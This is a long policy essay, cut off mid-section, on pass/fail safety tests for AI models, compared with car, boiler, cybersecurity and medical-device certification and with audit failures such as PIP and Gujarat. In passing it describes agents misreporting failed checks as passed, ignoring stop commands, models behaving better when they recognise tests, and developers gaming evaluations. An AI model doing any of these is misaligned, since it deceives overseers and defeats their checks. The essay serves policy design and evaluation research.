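Refusing clear weapons requests is a good candidate for a pass/fail test. Hardly anyone thinks a public chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent, and a refusal is easy to recognise. When a model does answer, an expert may have to check whether the answer would help, but a regulator could avoid this check by counting any attempt at instructions as a failure. The requests need to be clear because people disagree about how a model should answer ambiguous ones. For example, a question about how a virus spreads may come from a nursing student or a terrorist. Leaving such questions out makes the test fairer, but the test then misses the requests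 that a careful terrorist would send.

Agreement is even broader about child abuse imagery, and the definition of a failure is unlikely to change much. The EU's new ban already covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it. But testing is difficult because making or possessing such an image is a crime in many countries, so a tester who finds a failure may have committed an offence. Lawmakers would need to authorise particular testers and set rules for handling what they find. The test would also apply only to models that can produce images, so it could not be part of an identical set of tests for every general-purpose model.

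Disclosure is the easiest of the five to test. The tester sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human, in many languages and at different points in a conversation, and a program can grade most of the answers. The test needs a rule for some cases, such as role-play. If a user has asked the chatbot to play a ship's captain in a story, "I am the captain" is probably not a lie. The test should also include cases in which the company using the model has instructed it to pose as a person, since that is when a model is most likely to deny being an AI. Passing would remove only a modest danger, but one that affects a very large number of conversations.

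A stop command matters mainly for agents, because an agent that ignores it might keep deleting files, while a chatbot would only keep writing. In a simulation, the tester can interrupt the agent mid-task and read the log to see what it did next. The pass/fail rule has to define stopping, because halting halfway through a bank transfer may be worse than finishing or reversing it. The test should also include stop commands that prevent the agent from completing its task, since agreeing to stop after the work is done is weak evidence that it obeys stop commands.

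A regulator would also have to decide whether the stop test applies to the model or to the complete agent. An agent could pass because the surrounding software can shut it off whatever the model does, and a company that connects the same model to different tools might not have that off switch. The test therefore suits a complete agent better than a model on its own, and an agent would need to be tested again if its tools changed.

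Deception is the hardest to test for because a false answer may just be a mistake. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, a tester would need evidence that the model had the correct information and misled the user anyway before calling it deception. True statements can also mislead if they leave out something important, and people disagree about whether flattery or a tactful omission counts as deception. The tests may also lose their value if a model can recognise them and behave better than usual.

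A regulator could still test a narrow part of honesty. For example, a tester could ask an agent to run several software checks, make one impossible to run, and compare the agent's report with the log. The agent fails if it reports that every check succeeded. The test is inexpensive, and its result is observable and hard to dispute. But a model that reports its work correctly may still flatter users or mislead them about a product, so a pass would be evidence of accurate reporting but only weak evidence of honesty in general.

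## Have mandatory minimum tests made other products safer?

The best evidence comes from cars in the United States, where safety technology has saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Nobody knows how many of those lives the law saved, because carmakers adopted some of the technology before they had to. The evidence on steam boilers and basic cybersecurity is weaker, but these cases help show when a simple minimum can work.

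### Cars

The first US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards took effect on 1 January 1968. Each deals with a particular hazard, such as doors that fly open in a crash or steering columns that crush the driver's chest. Carmakers certify their own cars, but the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can test cars already on sale and order recalls.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015) estimated that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives on American roads from 1960 to 2012. The estimate combines many smaller studies. For each technology, NHTSA typically compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received it.

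Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have prevented 12.1% of the deaths, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have prevented 42% of those, leaving 510. Airbags would have prevented 25.3% of the remaining deaths, leaving 381.

The crash records list only fatal crashes, so Kahane ran this calculation in reverse. For every 381 drivers who died in such crashes despite having all three technologies, there should be 619 others who survived because of them. Kahane concedes that this takes "a leap of faith", since nobody can identify the 619.

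Over the whole period, deaths per mile travelled fell by 81%. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56%. Everything else, such as safer roads, better medical care and fewer young drivers, cut it by 57%. The two effects multiply, leaving about 19% of the original rate (44% of 43%).

These figures measure the effect of the technology, which is larger than the effect of the standards. Kahane counted equipment that carmakers installed before a standard required it, and some that no standard required, such as devices that tighten seat belts at the start of a crash. Better door locks, for example, saved an estimated 42,135 lives, but carmakers had generally introduced them in the 1960s under industry standards that the government later incorporated into its own.

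Seat belts account for more than half of the total, and for many years the main obstacle was that people didn't wear them. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because states began to require people to buckle up, and many of the belts had already been in the cars for years. A product standard could ensure that every car had belts, but a separate kind of law was needed to get people to wear them.

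Kahane also compares against a world in which cars never improved after 1955. Without federal standards, competition and lawsuits would presumably have produced some of the same improvements. Kahane adds that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter driver licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

The standards probably helped most the people whose cars would otherwise have lacked the technology. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was available in some cars by 2002. By 2012, a federal standard required it and every new car had it. It saved an estimated 1,362 lives that year, although only about a fifth of the cars on the road had it. Carmakers might have put it in every new car without the law, but it seems unlikely that they would have added it to every cheap model as quickly.

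Some standards had little measurable effect. NHTSA's studies found no statistically significant reduction in deaths for some technologies, and Kahane left those out. A tougher rear-impact test for fuel tanks, phased in from 2005, had saved an estimated 26 people by 2012. NHTSA was also evaluating its own rules, though it published unfavorable results.

### Steam boilers

American boilers exploded more than 2,000 times between 1880 and 1890, according to a contractor's blog post, Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015). Inspections were haphazard, and operators regularly turned up the pressure.

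In March 1905 a boiler explosion flattened the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state set up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published the resulting code in 1915 as a 114-page book. Most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law. As with European toy standards, private experts wrote the technical rules and governments gave them legal force.

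Some of the industry objected. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that several railway managers wanted different inspection rules for their boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in making boilers, protested "state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

ASME says the code contributed significantly to public safety. This is plausible, because a boiler with stronger walls and a working safety valve is less likely to burst, but ASME is judging its own code. Better steel would also have made boilers safer, and factories had fewer boilers to explode once they replaced steam engines with electric motors. A convincing study would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those in states that adopted it late.

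Regular inspections of boilers in use probably contributed to any improvement in safety, along with the rules for building them, because a well-built boiler can still explode if its owner runs it at too high a pressure.

### Five basic cybersecurity controls

The closest parallel to a short list of tests for AI models may be Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the British government launched in 2014. To get a certificate, an organisation needs five controls:

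- firewalls between its network and the internet
- secure settings on its computers and devices
- user accounts that give people only the access they need
- protection against malware
- prompt security updates

To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation completes a questionnaire, its board approves the answers, and an outside body checks them. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year. The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, but the UK government requires it for some of its contracts.

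Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that the designers focused on one threat, an attack over the internet using publicly known tools. Other experts suggested many more controls, but the designers kept to the five because every addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

The controls seem to work against that threat. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the official evaluation, cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt with 69% of 137 weaknesses fully and another 29% partly. These studies support the choice of controls, but they don't show that certified organisations suffer fewer attacks.

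The government's main evidence on that question comes from insurance. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a cyber insurance claim. The following year's review put the reduction in claims at 80%, comparing organisations with the same insurance policy. By late 2024 a minister was citing 92%, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

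Such a large difference is encouraging, but careful organisations are more likely to get a certificate. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms, careless firms make five, and all the careful firms join the scheme but none of the careless ones do. Certified firms would then make 80% fewer claims than uncertified firms even if the certificate did nothing. Firms with the same insurance policy can still differ in how careful they are.

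The official evaluation could not resolve this. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that had held a certificate and 516 that never had. It considered measuring organisations before and after they joined, but compared the two groups instead because that was quicker. It did not try to count successful attacks, because many organisations never experience one and others may not report it.

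Organisations certified under Cyber Essentials said they would very likely have adopted its controls without the scheme. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant full adoption, their average answers ranged from 8.4 for updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If they are right, the scheme changed little, but they may overestimate how careful they would have been. One large company said it had paid attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their lives only because of Cyber Essentials.

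The survey also suggests that simple requirements can reveal gaps that a more elaborate certificate misses. Of the 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a management-system standard for information security, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they support testing for specific protections as well as good management.

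Some organisations have suffered high-profile breaches while holding the certificate, according to *Mind the security gap*, a study of the scheme.

Uptake of Cyber Essentials is lowest among the smallest firms, which are also the least likely to have security staff. According to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of government data, the number of certificates issued to large firms in the year to June 2026 was about 52% of the number of large UK employers. For firms with fewer than ten staff, the figure was only 1.4%. A compulsory scheme would also cover firms that don't volunteer. It could improve their security more than that of volunteers, because they have more to fix, or less, because some would do only enough to get the certificate.

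### A ban on default passwords

Manufacturers used to ship many cameras, routers and other connected devices with the same password, and owners often never changed it. According to TechRadar's *IoT password ban a start, but admins can't afford to wait for regulators*, the Mirai malware exploited this to hijack more than 100,000 home routers with just 62 combinations of username and password. It then used the routers to flood websites with traffic.

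Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords and easily guessable ones in connected consumer products. Manufacturers must also publish how to report security problems and the minimum time they will provide security updates, according to *Regulations*, the government's guide to the law. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

As with the CE mark, manufacturers declare their own compliance. Retailers must check that the declaration exists, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes into Effect*. This check costs retailers little, but it doesn't require them to switch on the device.

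Shared default passwords now seem to be uncommon. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for consumers, tested six connected devices and found none with a shared or publicly known default password. An internet camera, the product most often associated with the problem, came with its device account switched off until the owner chose a password. The study also cites earlier research that located manuals for 170 devices and found a default password documented for 4.7% of them, or about eight.

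That result is consistent with a successful ban but doesn't prove that the ban caused the change. Six devices are a tiny sample, and a manual may not mention every password. Some manufacturers may also have changed their products to follow a European standard, described in the study, that contains the same password rule. To isolate the effect of British law, researchers would need to compare similar devices sold before and after April 2024, in Britain and elsewhere.

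Even full compliance would remove only one weakness, because owners could still choose poor passwords and attackers could still exploit flaws in the software.

### When a minimum works, and how AI compares

Lawmakers knew how boilers, cars and routers failed before they wrote the rules. Some dangers of AI models are also specific enough to test for, such as a model explaining how to make a nerve agent when asked. The leading developers already train their models to refuse such requests, so a minimum test would matter most for developers that don't, much as the standard requiring stability control mattered most for cars that would otherwise have been built without it.

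Regulators of boilers and cars also had plenty of accidents to learn from. The United States has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, which let NHTSA find out which technologies worked. Nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI models, so a regulator might never learn whether its test had prevented any. Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules after the disaster in Brockton, but an AI-assisted pandemic would do too much harm for regulators to wait for one before writing a test. The first tests for the worst dangers will therefore have to rely more on expert judgement, and some will probably be wrong.

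The American side-impact standard shows why a safety test should be close to real use. The original test slowly crushed a car's door, so carmakers put beams inside the doors. According to Kahane, these beams help mainly when a car slides into something fixed, such as a tree. In the 1990s NHTSA added a test with a moving impact. The stronger structure and padding that followed help mainly when another vehicle hits the side where the person is sitting.

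A refusal test that sends blunt requests in English may likewise do little for long conversations in other languages. It can at least use the same chat window as real users, which is more realistic than crushing a door in a laboratory. But trees don't look for the weakest part of a car, whereas people do look for ways around a model's refusals. (Realism can also fail without an attacker, as when diesel cars passed emissions tests in the laboratory and polluted far more on the road.)

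Cyber Essentials is meant to stop only common attacks that use publicly available tools, and organisations that face skilled attackers need further protection. A regulator could describe an AI test in the same way. A pass would mean that the model refuses plain requests from ordinary users, but not that it can resist a determined expert.

A minimum test lasts longer when the product is stable. The boiler code could last because boilers changed slowly, although it has grown from one book to 28. Cyber Essentials has to adapt faster, so it reviews its controls every year. AI models change faster still and became too capable for the British hacking tests within months, though a refusal test should last longer.

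Once a manufacturer follows the default-password rule and removes the shared password from a design, it is gone from every unit. Passing a refusal test gives less lasting assurance because any update can weaken a model's refusals. A pass would therefore need renewing much more often than the annual Cyber Essentials certificate.

**A way to fix or withdraw products.** AI's clearest advantage over other products is here, at least for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer can replace a faulty model for all its users at once, but a regulator needs the power to order this and the staff to notice the fault. Cars stay on the road for many years, so a new standard takes a long time to reach most drivers. Old cameras with shared passwords can also stay in homes long after a ban.

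A regulator can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. It can tell the developer to stop distributing the files, but it can't retrieve existing copies. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models. But users can remove the safety training, so passing a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests is weaker evidence of safety. The test would have to include versions that the tester had deliberately altered.

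## When does certification become box-ticking?

Certification becomes box-ticking when a company satisfies the form of a requirement but its product lacks the safety that the requirement was meant to secure. There are three common causes:

- Certifiers depend on money from the companies they judge.
- They check paperwork instead of products.
- Too few people are competent to do the checking.

Each cause needs a different remedy, and most real failures involve more than one.

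### Thirteen checks and the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone gel breast implants. European law required a notified body to assess them, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the implant's design, which specified a gel made by the company Nusil. Quality-system approval combined with a design examination is the most demanding of the standard European assessment procedures.

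In October 2002, PIP started filling many of its implants with a cheap homemade gel based on industrial silicone. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, TÜV made 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and January 2010 without discovering this. Government inspectors found the gel in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million of the implants worldwide. By one estimate there were 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women who had the implants later had them removed.

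The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, examined what the auditors could have seen. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard an audit was coming. The company deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records but never faked purchases of Nusil, the approved gel. Its records for 2004 therefore showed no Nusil purchases in a year when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November.

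TÜV argued that to spot the gap, the auditors would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, work out how much the implants needed and allow for existing stocks, which nobody does without a reason to be suspicious. This might excuse missing a small shortfall, but it is a poor excuse for missing a year with no purchases, and the court upheld the finding that this was an obvious anomaly. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed it.

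In a companion ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) noted that the auditors had also recorded large and repeated departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling. The auditors played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew closer to the company over the years. The main fault was that they checked documents and procedures instead of implants, but a certifier with less to lose from upsetting its client might have taken its own findings more seriously.

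### Did TÜV have a duty to look?

TÜV maintained that its job was to check only the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. Europe's highest court largely agreed with that reading of the law in force at the time.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that a look at the company's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), sets out three main findings:

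- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records.
- If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- Notified bodies are there to protect the people who end up using the devices, but national law decides when those people can claim compensation.

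Under this arrangement, a certifier that doesn't inspect the product is unlikely to find the evidence that would require an inspection. It could lawfully limit itself to checking paperwork until something went visibly wrong.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, according to the case history recorded with an earlier decision of the court (Bundesgerichtshof, 2016). In a later case, brought by a health insurer that had paid for patients' operations, the court ruled that TÜV had no contractual liability to women with the implants (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020). In the same judgment, the court accepted that a notified body can be liable outside contract, according to *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020), a note from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe.

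French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women. An appeal court found no fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. Two years later the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

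In its 2023 rulings, the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance, but it sent much of the rest of the case to a different appeal court, in Lyon. One reason was that the court in Aix had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although PIP only began using the wrong gel in late 2002 and the missing purchases dated from 2004.

TÜV also has a fair complaint, because PIP lied to it. The French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. But catching manufacturers who lie is a large part of a certifier's job. The threat of a lawsuit was a weak incentive to do this, because it took 13 years after the fraud came out to settle whether TÜV was at fault.

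### Grenfell Tower

Certification can also fail when it relies on product tests rather than paperwork, the apparent weakness at PIP. Manufacturers had the materials used on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, tested. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

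The panels were two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Their manufacturer, Arconic, sold them flat, for riveting to a wall, and folded into cassettes that hang on rails, the form used on Grenfell Tower. The inquiry found that Arconic had known since 2005, from its own tests, that the cassettes behaved very dangerously in a fire. Arconic kept this from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies construction products. In 2008 the BBA issued a certificate for the panels with a favourable statement about how they would behave in a fire.

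Most of the insulation behind the panels was a foam made by Celotex, which wanted to sell it for tall buildings. The relevant British test involves setting fire to a full-scale mock-up of a wall, several metres high. Celotex's first mock-up failed early in 2014. That May, the company added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards in critical places on a second mock-up, which passed. The testing laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), did not mention the boards in its report. The inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit in this. Celotex then advertised the foam as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

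Even an honest pass would not have justified that claim, because the test result applies only to the complete wall tested, with its particular panels, insulation and gaps. Kingspan, a rival manufacturer, had similarly relied for years on one successful wall test from 2005 to sell its insulation for tall buildings in general, even after changing what the insulation was made of. An AI company could make a similar claim by advertising an agent as safe because the model inside it had once passed a test as a plain chatbot.

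The inquiry attributed some of the certifiers' weakness to commercial pressure. It found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between its need to attract and keep customers and its duty to investigate their products rigorously. It also found that BRE, a government laboratory until 1997, had been too keen to accommodate its customers, and that the national accreditation body, which was supposed to monitor such organisations, had not been rigorous enough.

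Two of the inquiry's recommendations would be easy to copy for AI. A certificate should come with all the test results that support it, and a manufacturer should have to give the regulator the product's full testing history, including the failures. The regulator would then have had a record of the Celotex wall that failed as well as the one that passed.

The inquiry also wanted a new construction regulator to take over the certification of products. In 2025 the British government agreed to create a single regulator but refused to give it that job, arguing that issuing certificates would give the regulator a conflict of interest too. The objection has some merit, because a regulator that has certified a product may be slow to admit that it is dangerous, but the government's decision leaves certification with bodies that need customers.

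### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf, partly because the manufacturers have more engineers, who know the aircraft better. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

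A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and had not properly understood the software. In a 2016 Boeing survey whose results the committee published, 39% of respondents who did the delegated work said they had felt undue pressure. The conflict of interest and the shortage of expertise made each other worse. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff because it had too few of its own, so it also had few people who could tell when Boeing's staff were giving in to pressure.

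### Stricter certification, and a queue

After the PIP scandal, the EU rewrote its law on medical devices, adopting a regulation in 2017 that addresses what went wrong quite directly. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Generally, the same lead auditor may not audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Notified bodies also had to reapply for designation under tougher criteria.

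Many medical devices did not get through certification in time under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, authorities had designated only about 20 notified bodies to certify devices under it, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. These bodies had to assess new devices and reassess thousands already on the market. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the European Commission gave in January 2023.

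Most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, which could have left hospitals without devices they needed. In 2023 the EU therefore let manufacturers that met certain conditions keep selling devices under their old certificates, until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for the others. The stricter checks may well be better, but there were too few people to do them, so certificates from the discredited system stayed in use for years longer than planned. A law requiring an outside evaluation of every general-purpose AI model next spring would probably run into the same problem, and lawmakers would have to choose between delaying the models and allowing them without a proper evaluation.

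### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that certification can be repaired comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed how environmental auditors there got work and were paid.

Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The system had plenty of safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

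The old system was a clear case of box-ticking, and nobody believed its audit results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

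The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest with the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
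| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, which the study calls back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers also sent these staff to some of the plants still using the old system, to find out how honestly auditors reported under it.

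The legal limit for dust and soot from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the back-checkers measured, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

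Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5%, a cut of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it had been assigned than at the plants that had hired it. The drop therefore didn't come mainly from better auditors moving to the better-paid work. Most of the problem lay in the incentives, and fixing it didn't require finding more honest people.

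Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear effect on air pollution. This difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

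The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but mostly not enough to comply, and plants slightly over the limit stayed there. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It disconnected or threatened to close more than 70% of plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but fewer than 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty.

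The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted two years, and the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, under either system.

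### Who would check the AI models?

AI model evaluation has all three of the weaknesses that lead to box-ticking. Few people can test the most capable models, and Nguyen and colleagues expect them to be the scarcest resource of any new American oversight body. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Nguyen and colleagues explain that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. According to Hatheway, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from the companies it works with. Even the US government's testing centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements. An evaluator who takes no fee may still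 hesitate to publish a harsh report if they might lose access to the next model. None of this shows that METR or CAISI has softened a finding, but the pressures on PIP's and Gujarat's auditors were also invisible to outsiders at the time.

If the law required developers to hire an evaluator, as some American bills would, they could also shop around for a lenient one. Anthropic (2026), which would itself have to hire one, warns of this "evaluator shopping" in a policy framework for governments. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators, assign the best ones to developers at random, explore licensing, and pay for the work from government money or a common industry fund. These measures are similar to the Gujarat reforms. But Anthropic says only that agencies "could" assign evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It would require each developer to "regularly engage at least one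 qualified independent evaluator", which would leave the choice with the developer.

**Random assignment** deals most directly with shopping, since a developer can't reward leniency if it doesn't choose its next evaluator. It was easy to arrange in Gujarat, because dozens of firms could take the same standard measurements and more of them wanted the work than the researchers needed. Only a handful of organisations can thoroughly assess whether a leading model could help to make a biological weapon. If there were three candidates, a developer would soon know all of them, and an evaluator might need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes an auditor substantial effort. Simple tests would suit random assignment much better, because many competent software-testing firms could send 300 requests to a chatbot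 and count the refusals.

**Pooled funding.** A common fund would stop evaluators from depending on any single developer for fees, although they would still depend on the industry as a whole if developers paid into it. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated. They want standards to be written without industry money, and they want developers to commit funding and access together for several years so that neither can be quietly withdrawn. This joint commitment matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor who had reached the factory could measure what came out of its pipes. An AI evaluator with neutral funding can still do little if the developer refuses access.

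**Licensing** on its own has the weakest record of the three. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they held licences with qualification requirements and regular renewals. TÜV Rheinland had an official designation, and the BBA had accreditation. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but the threat of losing it deters bad evaluations only if somebody is likely to catch them. Strict licensing could also shrink an already small field, as reform did in medical devices.

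Anthropic's proposal mostly lacks a back-check. Agencies would rate evaluators on criteria such as the "rigor of public reasoning", but a well-argued report can still be wrong. The Gujarat bonus instead rewarded auditors for matching an independent measurement. For the hypothetical refusal test, a government body could repeat one evaluation in five with fresh requests and compare the scores.

A regulator would have to compare many results at once, because two honest testers who each send only 300 requests will often disagree by chance. It is harder to explain by chance why an evaluator counts fewer failures than the back-checks on model after model. The regulator could also look for a cluster of results just within the limit, the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. That pattern would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating, because a developer might honestly keep improving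 a model until it just passed and then stop.

Back-checks of this kind would cost far less for a chatbot than for a factory. PIP had time to hide its gel because it knew when the auditors were coming, but a tester can check a chatbot without warning by opening an ordinary customer account. This works only for models sold to the public and for behaviour that shows up in their answers. Evaluators would still need the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to check a model that a company uses internally or to test one with its safeguards switched off.

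## How are tests gamed, and what limits it?

Even an honest evaluator can get a misleading result if a company has prepared its product for the test. Some of this gaming is legal and does limited harm, and some is fraud. The methods, from mildest to worst, are improving only what the test measures, retaking the test until the score is good, training a model on the test questions, and building a product that behaves better during tests.

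### Strengthening only the tested side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that rates cars, introduced the small overlap crash test. A car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with a quarter of its width on the driver's side. Such crashes bypass the main structure at the front of a typical car. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good".

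IIHS took seven small SUVs with that rating and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, earned another "good". Three were rated "acceptable", two "marginal", and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The RAV4's cabin caved in by up to 13 inches more than it had on the driver's side, and its door opened.

Two of the SUVs looked different on each side after engineers removed the bumper covers. Two others looked symmetrical but caved in much further on the passenger's side, so an inspector could not have found the problem by looking.

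This was hardly cheating, since IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Every car on the road has a driver, but not always a passenger. Drivers did get better protection, but several manufacturers had improved only the side that was tested, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

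IIHS responded by rating the passenger's side too. None of the midsize cars in the 2017 tests had a poor or marginal structure on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). These were different models from the SUVs, so the results are not a direct before-and-after comparison. IIHS uses a cheaper method for roof strength. It picks the side to test at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both, as Mays explains in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*.

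A refusal test for chatbots could use the same method. If every test request is in English, a developer has little reason to work on refusals in Swahili. A regulator could instead publish a list of thirty languages and pick one at random for each request, without sending more requests.

A poorly designed scoring rule makes narrow preparation much easier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in which a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Slightly more than half are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure and beat five of the 21 models tested. China's limit on refusals prevents the similar trick of refusing every question.

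### Trying again until it passes

Suppose a model has a chance q of passing a test on each attempt. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − q)^k. Its chance of passing at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^k

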